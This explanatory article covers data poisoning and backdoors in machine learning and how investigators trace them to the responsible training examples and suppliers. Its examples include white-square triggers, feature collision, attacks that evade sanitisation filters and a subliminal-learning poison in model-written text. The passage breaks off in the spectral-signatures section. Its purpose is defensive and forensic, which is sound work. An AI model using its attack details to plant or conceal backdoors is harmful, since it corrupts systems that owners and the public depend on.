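# Tracing data poisoning to its source: which training data, and which contributors, corrupted a model

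## What tracing a poisoned model involves

Data poisoning means putting manipulated examples into a machine learning model's training data so that the model misbehaves. It is possible because few organisations produce all their own training data. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe several ways to poison a model. An outsider can leave corrupted files on the web for a scraper to collect, send them directly to whoever is compiling the dataset, or join a federated learning scheme, in which many devices train one shared model on data that stays with them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when the target was software that generated detection signatures for computer worms. Its short list of real incidents since then includes Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in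 less than a day in 2016, and bulk mailings meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter.

When a model fails in this way, its owner will want to know which training examples caused the failure and where they came from. Working back from an observed failure to the responsible data or contributors is called traceback. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) named this the poison traceback problem in *Poison Forensics*.

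### How training data shapes a model

Suppose a city wants software that reads road signs, and buys a million labelled photographs from twenty suppliers, 50,000 from each. Each photograph and its label, such as "stop" or "speed limit", make up one training example. The model is a neural network, a long calculation containing millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. It takes in the pixels of a photograph and outputs a probability for each label.

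Training adjusts the parameters until the probabilities fit the labels. The measure of misfit is the loss. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label in the dataset. If a photograph has the label "stop" and the network gives "stop" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, showing how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased. The training program moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction:

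θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(x, y; θ_old)

Here x is the photograph, y its label, θ the parameters, L the loss and η a small step size. An example's gradient therefore gives the direction and amount by which that example would change the model. In practice the program averages gradients over batches of examples and goes through the whole dataset many times, often saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way.

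Between the pixels and the answer, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called its hidden activations for that photograph, or its representation. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning, splits a network into a feature extractor, written φ, which turns the input into these numbers, and a classifier, which turns the numbers into a label. After training, stop signs tend to have similar activations, so on a plot they form one cloud of points and speed-limit signs form another. The decision boundary is the surface, in the space of all possible photographs, where the answer changes from one label to another. On the plot it appears as a line between the clouds.

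### Kinds of poisoning

Suppose one of the twenty suppliers is dishonest. The supplier's simplest option is a backdoor, which is misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The supplier takes photographs of stop signs, puts a small white square in a corner of each and labels them "speed limit", which is the target label. The network learns to associate the square with "speed limit" but still reads ordinary signs correctly. *BadNets*, the 2017 work that introduced backdoor poisoning, used this kind of patch. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) repeats the method with a white square of 3 × 3 pixels at poisoning rates (the share of the training data that is poison) of 5%, 10% and 20%.

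Researchers measure a backdoor by two numbers, both of which *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that receive the target label, and clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that the model gets right. An attacker wants both to be high. If they are, the city's acceptance tests won't reveal the backdoor, because they contain no white squares. The trigger can be a patch, a faint pattern over the whole image, or a physical object, such as a pair of sunglasses in an attack on face recognition.

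A targeted attack changes the model's answer for one or a few chosen inputs, without using a trigger, and leaves its other answers alone. Cinà and colleagues illustrate this with a decision boundary that isolates a single stop sign on the speed-limit side and otherwise hardly moves. They also question how well the published attacks would work on real roads, since many assume that the attacker knows the exact test image in advance, and nobody can control the lighting when a camera photographs a sign.

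Some attackers want the model to perform badly overall. This kind of attack, called indiscriminate or availability poisoning, shifts the decision boundary so that the model misclassifies many ordinary stop signs. NIST notes that owners can usually detect it from standard accuracy figures. It is also difficult to carry out against deep networks, where the clean-label versions that Cinà and colleagues review require control of a large fraction of the training set. Traceback matters more for backdoors and targeted attacks, because owners may not notice those until they have caused harm.

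Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the poisoned examples are mislabelled. The white-square attack is dirty-label poisoning because a photograph of a stop sign carries the label "speed limit", and a person looking through the data could spot the mistake. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only the inputs and the labels stay correct. This is a realistic threat wherever someone other than the attacker does the labelling. NIST gives the example of malware, where attackers can submit files to a shared platform and antivirus signatures supply the labels.

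It may seem odd that correctly labelled data could mislead a model. One method, feature collision, does it as follows. The attacker picks a stop sign z that the model should misread, takes a photograph x of a speed-limit sign, and looks for a faint change δ to the pixels that makes

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(z)‖²

as small as possible, which is to say that the two images end up with nearly the same hidden activations. A human checker sees a speed-limit sign with the right label. In the network's representation, however, the altered photograph sits next to z, and training on it extends the speed-limit region over that spot. The method depends on the attacker knowing φ, and on φ staying much the same during training. It tends to fail when the owner trains the whole network from scratch, although other clean-label methods do work there.

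### Whether, which and who

An investigator has to establish whether the model is poisoned, which training examples poisoned it, and who supplied them. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions may help very little with the others.

A misread stop sign does not by itself show that a model was poisoned. Classifiers make mistakes, and an attacker can also alter a photograph at the time of use without touching the training data, which is called an evasion attack. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) recommends that every investigation keep open the null hypothesis that a properly functioning model produced a harmful output without any attack. Conversely, an inspector might reconstruct the white square from the finished network and have good grounds to call the model poisoned, but still not have identified any of the bad photographs.

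Finding the poisoned examples is difficult because they work as a group. Removing one of several hundred doctored photographs will probably leave the backdoor intact, so testing them one at a time reveals little, and there are far too many possible subsets to try. The search is feasible because the model has to learn something from the poison. *TraceGuard* (2026) argues that successful poisons have effects in common, while clean examples spread their effects over many concepts. These shared effects may show up in gradients, activations or the model's decision boundary.

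However, NIST reports a result that a backdoor can't be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature of the data without assuming something about the attack. Suppose an honest supplier's camera prints a white date stamp in the corner of its photographs, and this supplier happened to photograph mostly speed-limit signs. The network may well learn the same connection that the dishonest supplier wanted it to learn. Statistics on the training set can show which photographs are responsible, but not whether anyone meant harm.

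Tracing poisoned examples to the people responsible requires provenance, the record of where each example came from and what was done to it. Even a perfect list of poisoned files identifies nobody if the delivery records are gone. Good records may still lead only to a reseller, or to a firm whose server someone else broke into. Shan and colleagues also warn of false flags, in which an attacker arranges a failure to put the blame on an innocent data provider, and they want a human to confirm the finding before anyone acts on it.

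### Screening and traceback

Screening happens before any failure is known. The city checks the photographs, or the finished network, for signs of tampering without knowing the trigger, the target label, or whether there is any poison to find. Each screening method therefore has to assume something about what poison looks like, such as that its activations are outliers or that the trigger is small and always in the same place. An attacker can evade screening by breaking that assumption, or by getting into the server and tampering with the photographs after the check and before training.

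Traceback starts from an observed failure, such as a photograph of a stop sign that the deployed model read as "speed limit". With this much extra information, the investigator can look for the training examples that pushed the model towards that answer on that photograph, and test suspected examples by checking whether the failure persists without them. The investigator also has more time, since the work need not keep pace with incoming data. However, the harm has already happened, and the result covers only the poison behind that one failure, so a second backdoor planted by someone else would remain.

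The two tasks call for different materials.

| Material | Screening | Traceback |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes, except for methods that examine only the finished model | Yes |
| Trained model | Only for methods that use activations, gradients or the boundary | Yes, in most methods |
| Checkpoints or gradients saved during training | Seldom | Some methods |
| Clean reference data, known to be free of poison | Often, to set a standard of what is normal | Some methods |
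| The failing input and the model's output | Not yet in existence | Yes, exactly as they occurred |
| Provenance records | Helpful | Yes, to get from examples to contributors |

Some of this evidence is easy to lose. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) observes that tracing methods for federated learning typically assume gradient information was stored during training, but nobody keeps it for code-completion models. Access also depends on who owns the model. The city in the example trained its own network and holds everything, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun call white-box access. If it had licensed the model from a vendor, it would have its own logs (grey-box access), and an outside regulator might have only inputs and outputs (black-box access). Training data and its history are the most durable evidence, and often the most informative about poisoning, but they usually stay with the developer,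 out of reach of the party first harmed.

### How often an accusation is right

Three rates describe how well a detector performs. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that it finds. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and is the most important of the three for anyone thinking of blaming a supplier.

Let the dishonest supplier have slipped 250 poisoned photographs into the city's million, a poisoning rate of 0.025%. The city runs a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which sounds excellent. It flags about 248 of the 250 poisons. It also flags 1% of the other 999,750 photographs, or roughly 10,000. Of some 10,250 flagged photographs, then, 248 are poison, and the precision is about 2.4%. In general, with poisoning rate π, recall R and false positive rate F,

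precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

When π is tiny, innocent examples so outnumber the poison that even a small F produces far more false flags than correct ones. Ignoring this is the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a computer system that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate near 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Similarly, the city's detector would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 4,000 for half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, and about 1 in 77,000 for 95% to be correct.

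Precision therefore depends on both the detector and the data, and a figure measured on one dataset does not carry over to another. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this outside poisoning, with a detector that looked for economic announcements in the movements of a stock-index future. They ran it on three sets of candidate dates, in which real announcements made up 100%, 82% and about 10%. The share of false detections was 0%, 9% and 81.7%, respectively. Averaging the precision on the first two sets would have given a prediction of 95.5% for the third, where the true figure was 18.3%.

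Published tests of poison detectors can lead to the same mistake, because experimenters often poison a large part of the data. Cinà and colleagues class anything up to 10% as a small amount. The city's detector would have a precision of 92% at a 10% poisoning rate, but 50% at 1%. High precision in such a test is therefore weak evidence of how a detector would perform on a dataset with 250 poisons in a million, and the false positive rate is more useful.

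Counting flags by supplier helps up to a point. At a 1% false positive rate, each honest supplier in the example collects about 500 flags, so accusing every supplier with a flagged photograph would mean accusing all twenty. The dishonest one would have about 745, which stands out clearly if the detector's errors are random. But the errors may not be random, and a supplier who photographs signs in snow could get several hundred extra flags for that reason alone. And if ten suppliers had each delivered 25 of the poisoned photographs, each would have about 25 flags more than the usual 500, which is hardly more than the ordinary variation between honest suppliers.

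## Checking data and its suppliers at collection time

The best time to deal with a poisoned photograph is before training, when no model depends on it and the city can still refuse the delivery or ask the supplier about it. The city can look for unusual photographs and test whether a supplier's whole delivery makes the model better or worse. It should also record what arrived, from whom and when, in case an investigator has to trace a photograph later.

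### Outlier filters

Most checks on individual examples look for outliers. Cinà and colleagues reason that poison must differ from the rest of the training data to affect training. A filter therefore scores each example by how unusual it is and discards the highest-scoring ones. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes five such filters, all of which estimate what is normal from the incoming data, including any poison in it.

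In the formulas below, x is the list of numbers that describes an example (pixel values, say, or word counts), y is its label, and μ_y is the centre of class y, meaning the average of all examples with that label. The sphere filter measures how far an example lies from the centre of its own class:

s(x, y) = ‖x − μ_y‖

Suppose two numbers describe each photograph, and the class centres are (0, 0) for stop signs and (4, 0) for speed-limit signs. A new photograph labelled "stop" is at (1, 9), so its sphere distance is √(1² + 9²), or about 9.06. If nearly all the other stop signs lie within 5 of their centre, the filter discards the new photograph.

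The slab filter ignores every direction except the line that joins the two class centres, on the grounds that this is the direction that matters for telling the classes apart:

s(x, y) = |(μ₂ − μ₁)ᵀ(x − μ_y)| / ‖μ₂ − μ₁‖

Koh and colleagues leave out the division, which changes the scale of the scores but not their order. For the point (1, 9), the numerator is 4 × 1 + 0 × 9 = 4 and the denominator is 4, so the slab distance is only 1. If ordinary stop signs vary by up to 2 along this line, the slab filter keeps the photograph. The reverse can also happen. A photograph at (3.5, 0) labeled "stop" sits among the speed-limit signs, but its sphere distance is 3.5, which is within the limit of 5. The slab filter discards it because its slab distance, also 3.5, exceeds the limit of 2.

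The nearest-neighbour filter scores an example x by its distance to the k-th closest example in the dataset, without using class centres. Koh and colleagues set k to 5. A clean photograph usually has several similar ones nearby, while a photograph alone at (1, 9) would be far from its fifth-closest neighbour. This filter can work for classes that have odd shapes or form several clusters, such as stop signs by day and by night, whose average might lie in an empty region between the two.

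The loss filter first trains a preliminary model on everything that has arrived and then discards the examples that this model fits worst:

s(x, y) = ℓ(θ; x, y)

θ stands for the preliminary model's parameters. Koh and colleagues used support vector machines, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. The loss for these models is max(0, 1 − y·g(x)), where the label y is +1 or −1 and g(x) is the model's score. If stop signs are labelled +1 and the preliminary model is g(x) = 2 − x₁, which puts the boundary halfway between the class centres, the photograph at (1, 9) has a loss of 0 and the one at (3.5, 0) has a loss of 2.5. The loss filter therefore gives the same result as the slab filter for both photographs. Koh and colleagues note that the two filters are closely related for linear models, except that the loss filter learns which direction matters.

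The fifth filter uses singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of finding the few directions that account for most of a dataset. If the columns of a matrix V hold the k most important directions, the score is the length of whatever part of x they fail to capture:

s(x) = ‖(I − VVᵀ)x‖

Koh and colleagues choose k so that about 5% of the data, measured by squared size, is left over. If the photographs in the example lie mostly along the horizontal axis, V contains the single direction (1, 0). Removing that direction from (1, 9) leaves (0, 9), which gives a score of 9, while (3.5, 0) scores 0 because nothing is left over.

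None of these filters works very well against the white-square backdoor when x is a list of raw pixels. In a greyscale photograph of 32 × 32 pixels, with values from 0 for black to 1 for white, a white square of 3 × 3 pixels changes nine values by at most 1 each, so it moves the photograph by at most √9 = 3. Making the whole photograph brighter by 0.2 moves it by 0.2 × √1024 = 6.4. A change in lighting can therefore affect the score more than the trigger does. A filter might still catch a dirty-label photograph by its wrong label, but clean-label photographs are labelled correctly. Many later methods apply the same formulas to the hidden activations of a trained network, where a learned trigger can have a much larger effect.

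The cut-off also limits what a filter can reveal about a supplier. Koh and colleagues discard the top 5% of each class, a common threshold when nobody knows what a poisoned score looks like. In the city's case, this would discard 50,000 of a million photographs. Even if all 250 poisoned photographs were among them, the precision would be only 0.5%. Losing 49,750 good photographs may be acceptable if it leaves a clean dataset, but the list of discarded photographs is useless for identifying suspects.

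### Attackers who expect the filters

Koh and colleagues tested the five filters against an attacker who had prepared for them. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure, and could add poisoned examples amounting to 3% of the clean data. The defender then used one of the filters to discard the most unusual 5% of each class, and trained a support vector machine on the rest. The attacker did not know which filter the defender would use, so Koh and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it substantially raised the test error against all five.

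On the Enron spam-detection dataset, which has 4,137 training emails, about 124 poisoned emails were enough to raise the test error from 3% to 24%. On IMDB film reviews, which the model had to classify as favourable or unfavourable, the error rose from 12% to 29%. The filters failed because the attacker could choose the poisoned examples together so that each one looked ordinary by the filters' standards. Computation was not a serious obstacle either, as the fastest of the three attacks took 27 seconds on two processor cores to find poisoned examples that raised the Enron error to 17%.

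The filters still helped somewhat. Without the sphere filter, an attacker could place poison arbitrarily far from the rest of the data and do unlimited damage. The slab filter cut the damage by a few percentage points on each dataset. The attack had hardly any effect on a simple image task, telling handwritten 1s from 7s, which agrees with an earlier mathematical guarantee for the sphere and slab filters on that dataset. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text datasets are easier to attack because they have far more features and their classes overlap more. When the defender trained the model in a way the attacker had not expected, by using a different loss function or stopping early, the loss filter caught much more of the poison, but the attacks still worked against the other four filters.

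These results concern indiscriminate attacks on linear models, and planting a backdoor is easier. Later work supports the general point. Cinà and colleagues matched published defences with published attacks and found three types of attack that no method of cleaning the training data had yet stopped. One was a clean-label form of indiscriminate poisoning. The other two were backdoor attacks, one using a natural object as the trigger and the other using poison that the attacker optimises against a simulated training run. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, still rates most defences applied during training as largely ineffective against clean-label poison and stealthy backdoors.

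One remedy is to have people verify a small set of clean examples and compare all other data with it, but attackers can then target that set. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests in which five such defences failed when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned. Checking the set by hand may not prevent this if the poison is clean-label. *SAGE* proposes keeping the poisoned examples that inspectors find, labelled as poison, and comparing incoming data with both sets. A city that had once caught a dishonest supplier would have such examples, though they would help most against an attacker who used similar methods.

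Filters that use a trained model also lose accuracy when attackers adapt. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tests one on text summarisation models at a poisoning rate of 10%. The filter ranks training examples by their estimated influence on the model, and its average recall was 90.4%. Recall fell to 73.8% when the attacker spread the poison evenly over the whole range of influence. A separate test of the finished models still identified all of them as poisoned, so the attacker had made the responsible examples harder to find but had not hidden the corruption itself.

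Filtering may not work on text written by another model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a poisoning attack based on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text even though the text seems unrelated to the trait. The poison survived 11 defences that work on the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. Knowing exactly how the attacker had placed the poison did not help to filter it out. If an example contains nothing that a filter can recognise, the remaining clue at collection time is where the example came from, which is a reason to check suppliers as well as files.

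### Testing whole sources

The city could train with and without an example and see which model works better, instead of asking whether the example looks odd. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) introduced this idea as Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, to defend SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns how strongly each word suggests spam. In the paper's dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails that contain an entire dictionary. Users or administrators mark these as spam, so the filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam and starts to filter out legitimate email. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, one version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate email.

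To test an email, RONI draws 20 messages for training and 50 for validation from the existing pool. It trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new email, then counts how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong. It averages this count over five random draws and rejects the email if the average exceeds a threshold. The training set is small because the effect of a single email would be too small to see in a set of 10,000.

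Nelson and colleagues tried RONI on seven variants of the dictionary attack and on 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between the two figures caught all the attack emails without flagging any ordinary spam. The experiment was small, and dictionary attack emails are about as conspicuous as poison can be because each contains tens of thousands of words.

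RONI failed completely on a subtler attack. A company that wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid might send the customer spam containing the rival's name, its products and phrases the bid is likely to use, so that the filter will block the bid. RONI could not distinguish these emails from ordinary spam, because they harm one future message and the validation set contains nothing like it. RONI has the same weakness against backdoors, since the validation set contains no triggers.

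There is also a problem of cost, since RONI has to train at least one model for each example. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed in 2017 to test data in groups that share an origin. An attacker can usually compromise only some of the sensors, accounts or suppliers that provide data, so the poison should be concentrated in a few groups. Their method needs a provenance record for each example and a choice of which part of the record to group by, such as the device, its software version or the user account. When the city has a trusted test set, the procedure is as follows:

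1. Divide the untrusted data into groups by origin, for example one group per supplier.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except the first group.
3. Compare the two on the trusted test set. If the model without the group is more accurate, flag the group and remove it for good.
4. Repeat with the next group, using whatever data remains.

The city then needs a few dozen training runs instead of a million. Grouping also makes the poison's effect easier to see, because the method removes all of one supplier's poison at once.

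A second version works without any trusted data by setting aside half of each group for evaluation. A dishonest source then contributes to the evaluation data too and can distort its own test, so provenance records are also needed to identify which evaluation points to remove. Baracaldo and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulation of 200 honest points, each a single number, with the true boundary between the two classes at 0. A dishonest source adds 30 points, 10 at x = 10 and 20 at x = 1, all with the label that belongs below the boundary. A model trained on half of all the data puts the boundary at 2.84, and one trained without the dishonest source puts it at −0.20. The second model is closer to the true boundary but scores lower on the evaluation half, with 78% accuracy against 82%, because it disagrees with the poisoned labels there. Once Baracaldo and colleagues remove the source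 from the evaluation data too, that model scores 93%.

Their main experiments compared the first version with an improved form of RONI, using simulated sensors that were either entirely honest or entirely dishonest. The table gives the final model's accuracy in a set of runs where each sensor supplied 50 data points.

| Dishonest sensors | No defence | Improved RONI | Grouping by sensor | All poison removed |
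|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 40% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 73.8% | 92.7% |

Grouping helped a lot when the attacker controlled many sensors, although the result was still far below that of a perfectly cleaned dataset. When only 10% of the sensors were dishonest, grouping gave worse results than no defence. Baracaldo and colleagues attribute this to the size of the groups, since wrongly removing one discards a lot of good data. In a related experiment with 1,000 training points, the method needed at least 120 trusted test points to improve on no defence, and its detection was close to perfect with 280.

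The city's case is harder than these simulations. Its dishonest supplier delivered 250 poisoned photographs and 49,750 good ones, so removing the whole delivery might well make the model less accurate, and the test would clear the supplier. Ten suppliers who each delivered 25 poisoned photographs would be even harder to catch, because removing any one of them leaves 225 poisoned photographs in place. Baracaldo and colleagues assume that sources act independently and leave collusion to later work. Their rule also flags a group if removing it improves the model at all. If an honest supplier's photographs make no real difference, the model may score slightly higher without them by chance. A flag is therefore a reason to look more closely at a delivery, but it is far from proof of poisoning.

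Because of these limits, testing by source is most useful against suppliers whose data is bad throughout, whether from malice or carelessness. It would work against a backdoor only if the evaluation set contained the trigger. Comparing models trained with and without a group of data becomes much more informative once an investigator has an input on which the model fails.

### What a record needs for later blame

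That later comparison, like any traceback to a supplier, depends on the records made at collection. To be useful, these records have to settle disputes with suppliers. A spreadsheet of file names and suppliers would be a start, but an accused supplier could still say that the file had changed since delivery, that somebody else had sent it, or that it arrived after the contract ended.

The first dispute calls for a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from the contents of a file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the city stores the hash of each photograph on delivery, it can show later that the photograph it trained on is the one it received. Each photograph should have its own hash, because a single hash for a delivery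 of 50,000 would show that something had changed but not which photograph.

A digital signature deals with the second dispute. The supplier keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It signs the list of hashes with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature is genuine and that the list hasn't changed since. The supplier then can't plausibly deny having sent those files, unless someone has stolen its private key.

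*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes VAMP, a system that combines hashes and signatures and was adapted from one for authenticating news photographs and videos. The publisher of a dataset creates a manifest, a small file that holds an identifier, hashes of the data and labels, and some descriptive information. The publisher signs the manifest, and certificates like those used by websites link the signing key to a named organisation. For a large dataset, the manifest can hold a separate hash for each block of data, so a training program can check each block as it reads it.

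Data rarely goes into training exactly as it arrived. The city might crop its photographs, shrink them and merge the twenty deliveries into one file, and each step changes the hashes. VAMP handles this with back-pointers. Whoever produces a new version of a dataset gives it a new manifest, which lists the manifests of the versions it came from. A model's manifest can point to its training data in the same way. An investigator can then follow the pointers from the finished model back through each step to the original suppliers.

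The date inside a signed file comes from the signer's own clock, which the signer can set to any time. Stokes and colleagues therefore also write each manifest, or its hash, to a distributed ledger, a shared log that preserves the order in which entries arrived. Suppose a supplier reports in March that someone has stolen its private key, and the city then finds poison in a delivery with the supplier's signature and a February date. If the manifest was in the ledger before the theft, the supplier needs to explain the poison, but if it first appeared there in April, the thief could have signed and backdated it.

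Arrival times can also help with detection. Koh and colleagues describe a method from 2008 that assumes an attack will show up only in short stretches of time within data collected over a long enough period. If 200 of an investigator's suspect photographs arrived on the same night, a record that gives only the year would not show it.

All of this protects data from tampering after the supplier signs it. It doesn't stop a supplier from poisoning the photographs before signing them, though the signature will be evidence if the city later finds the poison. Stokes and colleagues claim protection only against attacks that alter a dataset after its publisher has created a manifest, and they assume that the computers running the system are secure. In 2021 they found that people copied training data widely but rarely authenticated it with more than one hash of an outdated type on a website.

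### CalTrain

Hospitals or banks that want to train a model together may have legal reasons not to show each other their data, and then no one can inspect the examples. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) presents a system for this situation. Participants encrypt their data and send it to a central server, which decrypts it only inside an enclave, a protected area of the processor's memory that even the server's operator can't read. The system also uses each participant's key to verify where the data came from, and discards anything that comes from an unregistered source or shows signs of tampering in transit.

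For each training example, CalTrain stores a fingerprint, the label, the source and a hash. The fingerprint is the example's activations just before the trained network's final layer. When a user reports a wrong answer, the system computes the same activations for the failing input and looks for the closest fingerprints among training examples with the label that the model wrongly gave. The investigator uses the source entries to identify who supplied those examples and asks them for the originals. The hash lets the investigator detect whether a participant has handed over a harmless replacement.

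Gu and colleagues tried this on a face recognition model with a backdoor, in which a stamp in the corner of a photograph made the model identify anyone as the actor A.J. Buckley. For each stamped photograph they tested, they looked up the nine closest training examples in the records. For a photograph of the director Ridley Scott, all nine were poisoned. For one of the actress Eleanor Tomlinson, three were ordinary photographs of women mislabelled as Buckley, and the other six were poisoned. Gu and colleagues think that both the mislabelled and the poisoned examples contributed to the error. An investigator who accused everyone who supplied an example on such a list would therefore have accused some people of poisoning who had only made a labelling mistake.

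They illustrate the method with three queries and a plot of the fingerprints but give no precision or recall, so it is unclear how often it would point to the right participant. The scheme also needs participants to cooperate. If a participant says it has deleted the original, the investigator has only a fingerprint and a hash, neither of which shows what was in the picture. The city could avoid this problem by keeping the photographs.

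### Datasets stored as links

Many image datasets are published as lists of web addresses and image labels, and each user downloads the pictures from the original websites. This saves the publisher storage and some copyright trouble, but two people who download the same dataset a year apart may get different pictures.

The original face dataset is a list of links with the position of the face in each picture. While checking their results, Gu and colleagues looked through the 1,000 entries for Buckley by hand and found that 49.7% led to correct photographs of him, 24.3% were clearly mislabelled, and 26.0% no longer led to any picture. These figures describe one person in one dataset, and the dead links were probably due to ordinary neglect. But when a website's owner lets its address lapse, someone else can register it and put new pictures where the old ones were. The links and labels stay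 the same, so a signature on the list would still be valid, even though the people who wrote the labels never saw the new pictures.

The publisher can prevent this by including a hash of each picture with its link, so that anyone downloading the dataset can reject pictures that have changed. The check also rejects pictures that a website has merely compressed again, and the dataset shrinks as the web changes. A hash can't restore a picture that is no longer online, so whoever trains the model should keep a copy of each file as downloaded, along with its address, its hash and the time of the download. The time is needed because a website can change owners between the publisher compiling the list and the city downloading the pictures, and an investigator who knows only the address could easily accuse the wrong owner.

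## Signs of poisoning in hidden activations

A trigger too small for a filter on raw pixels to detect may still greatly change a trained network's hidden activations. Several detectors therefore train a network on the untrusted data, then look for examples whose activations form a separate group from others with the same label. The network may contain the backdoor, so the city would use it only for this search and would repair or replace it afterwards.

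### Why the activations may differ

Suppose the last hidden layer of the city's network, the one just before the answer, has only two activations. The first is high when a photograph shows the border and digits of a speed-limit sign, and the second is high when there is a white square in the corner. An ordinary speed-limit photograph might have the activations (5, 0), and a photograph of a doctored stop sign might have (0, 5). If the network's score for "speed limit" is the sum of the two activations, both photographs score 5 and receive the same label, but the distance between their activations is √50, or about 7.1.

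Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, argue that the network assigns one label for two different reasons, and that its activations should show the difference. They also expect doctored stop signs to stay fairly close to ordinary stop signs, because a network with a successful backdoor can still tell stop signs from speed-limit signs. Training does much less to make the network separate, say, new speed-limit signs from faded ones. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, add that the trigger is a very reliable clue to the target label, so training should strengthen its signal.

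Both groups tested whether their methods needed the network's activations or would work on raw images. Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of a set of handwritten digits, then sorted the images into poisoned and clean by clustering. They sorted 58.6% correctly using raw pixels and 99.97% using activations. Tran and colleagues tried their method on raw images and found the signal too weak to detect.

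Still, a network could give poisoned and clean examples the same label even if their activations were nearly the same. All the methods below depend on some version of an assumption called latent separability, which is that poisoned and clean examples separate in the activations.

### Activation clustering

The city could apply Chen and colleagues' method as follows:

1. Train a network on all the photographs, including any poisoned ones.
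2. Run each photograph through the network and save the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Take one label at a time and compress each photograph's activations to about ten numbers, using a standard technique called independent component analysis.
4. Split the photographs with that label into two groups, using k-means.
5. Decide whether either group is poison.

K-means starts with two provisional centres. It assigns each photograph to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It produces two groups even when a class is entirely clean, so the result depends heavily on the last step, deciding whether either group is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to decide this.

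Comparing the sizes of the two groups in each class takes the least compute. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while poisoned ones split into a small group of poison and a large group of clean examples. But two clean classes split 30 to 70 and one poisoned class split 29 to 71, so size alone hardly distinguished these classes.

Another option is the silhouette score, which measures how much closer examples lie to their own group than to the other. A high score suggests the two groups are real. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33 and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11, so the ranges overlap.

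The most reliable test was exclusionary reclassification. The city would remove the suspicious group, train a new network on everything else, and run the removed photographs through it. If they are stop signs with white squares, the new network should mostly read them as stop signs, because it hasn't learned to associate the square with speed limits. The score is

l / p

where l is the number of removed photographs that the new network gives their original label, and p is the number that it gives the most common other label. A score below 1 indicates poison. In ten comparisons, poisoned groups scored at most 0.13 and clean groups at least 3.5. The test also reveals what the poisoned examples originally showed, but it requires another training run for each suspicious group. It also relies on the labels being wrong. A clean-label poison that really shows a speed-limit sign would probably keep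 its label, and the test would clear it.

One of Chen and colleagues' experiments closely resembles the city's problem. They took American traffic signs from the LISA dataset, added a picture of a sticky note to some stop signs and labelled these "speed limit". Activation clustering found every poisoned image without flagging any clean ones, at poisoning levels of 15% and 33%. It did equally well when they used a mixture of stop and speed-limit signs to poison the class of warning signs, which contains many different designs.

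These are very high levels of poison. Suppose 100,000 of the city's photographs are labelled "speed limit", so the 250 doctored ones make up 0.25% of the class. K-means searches for the split that most reduces the average squared distance between examples and their centres. If the clean activations follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, splitting them down the middle reduces this average by about 0.64σ². Isolating a share ε of poison at distance d, in some other direction, reduces it by ε(1 − ε)d². Ignoring compression, isolating the poison is the better split once d reaches about 2.7σ when ε is 10%, but only once it reaches about 16σ when ε is 0.25%. If the poison is closer than that, k-means will probably divide the class by some ordinary difference, such as day and night.

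### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues don't divide the class into groups. They score each example by its position along the direction in which the class varies most. For each label, the procedure is:

1. Calculate the average activations R̄ of all examples with that label.
2. Subtract R̄ from the activations R(x) of each example x, which centres the data on zero.
3. Find the top singular vector v, which is the direction in which the centred data has the largest squared spread.
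4. Give each example the score s(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
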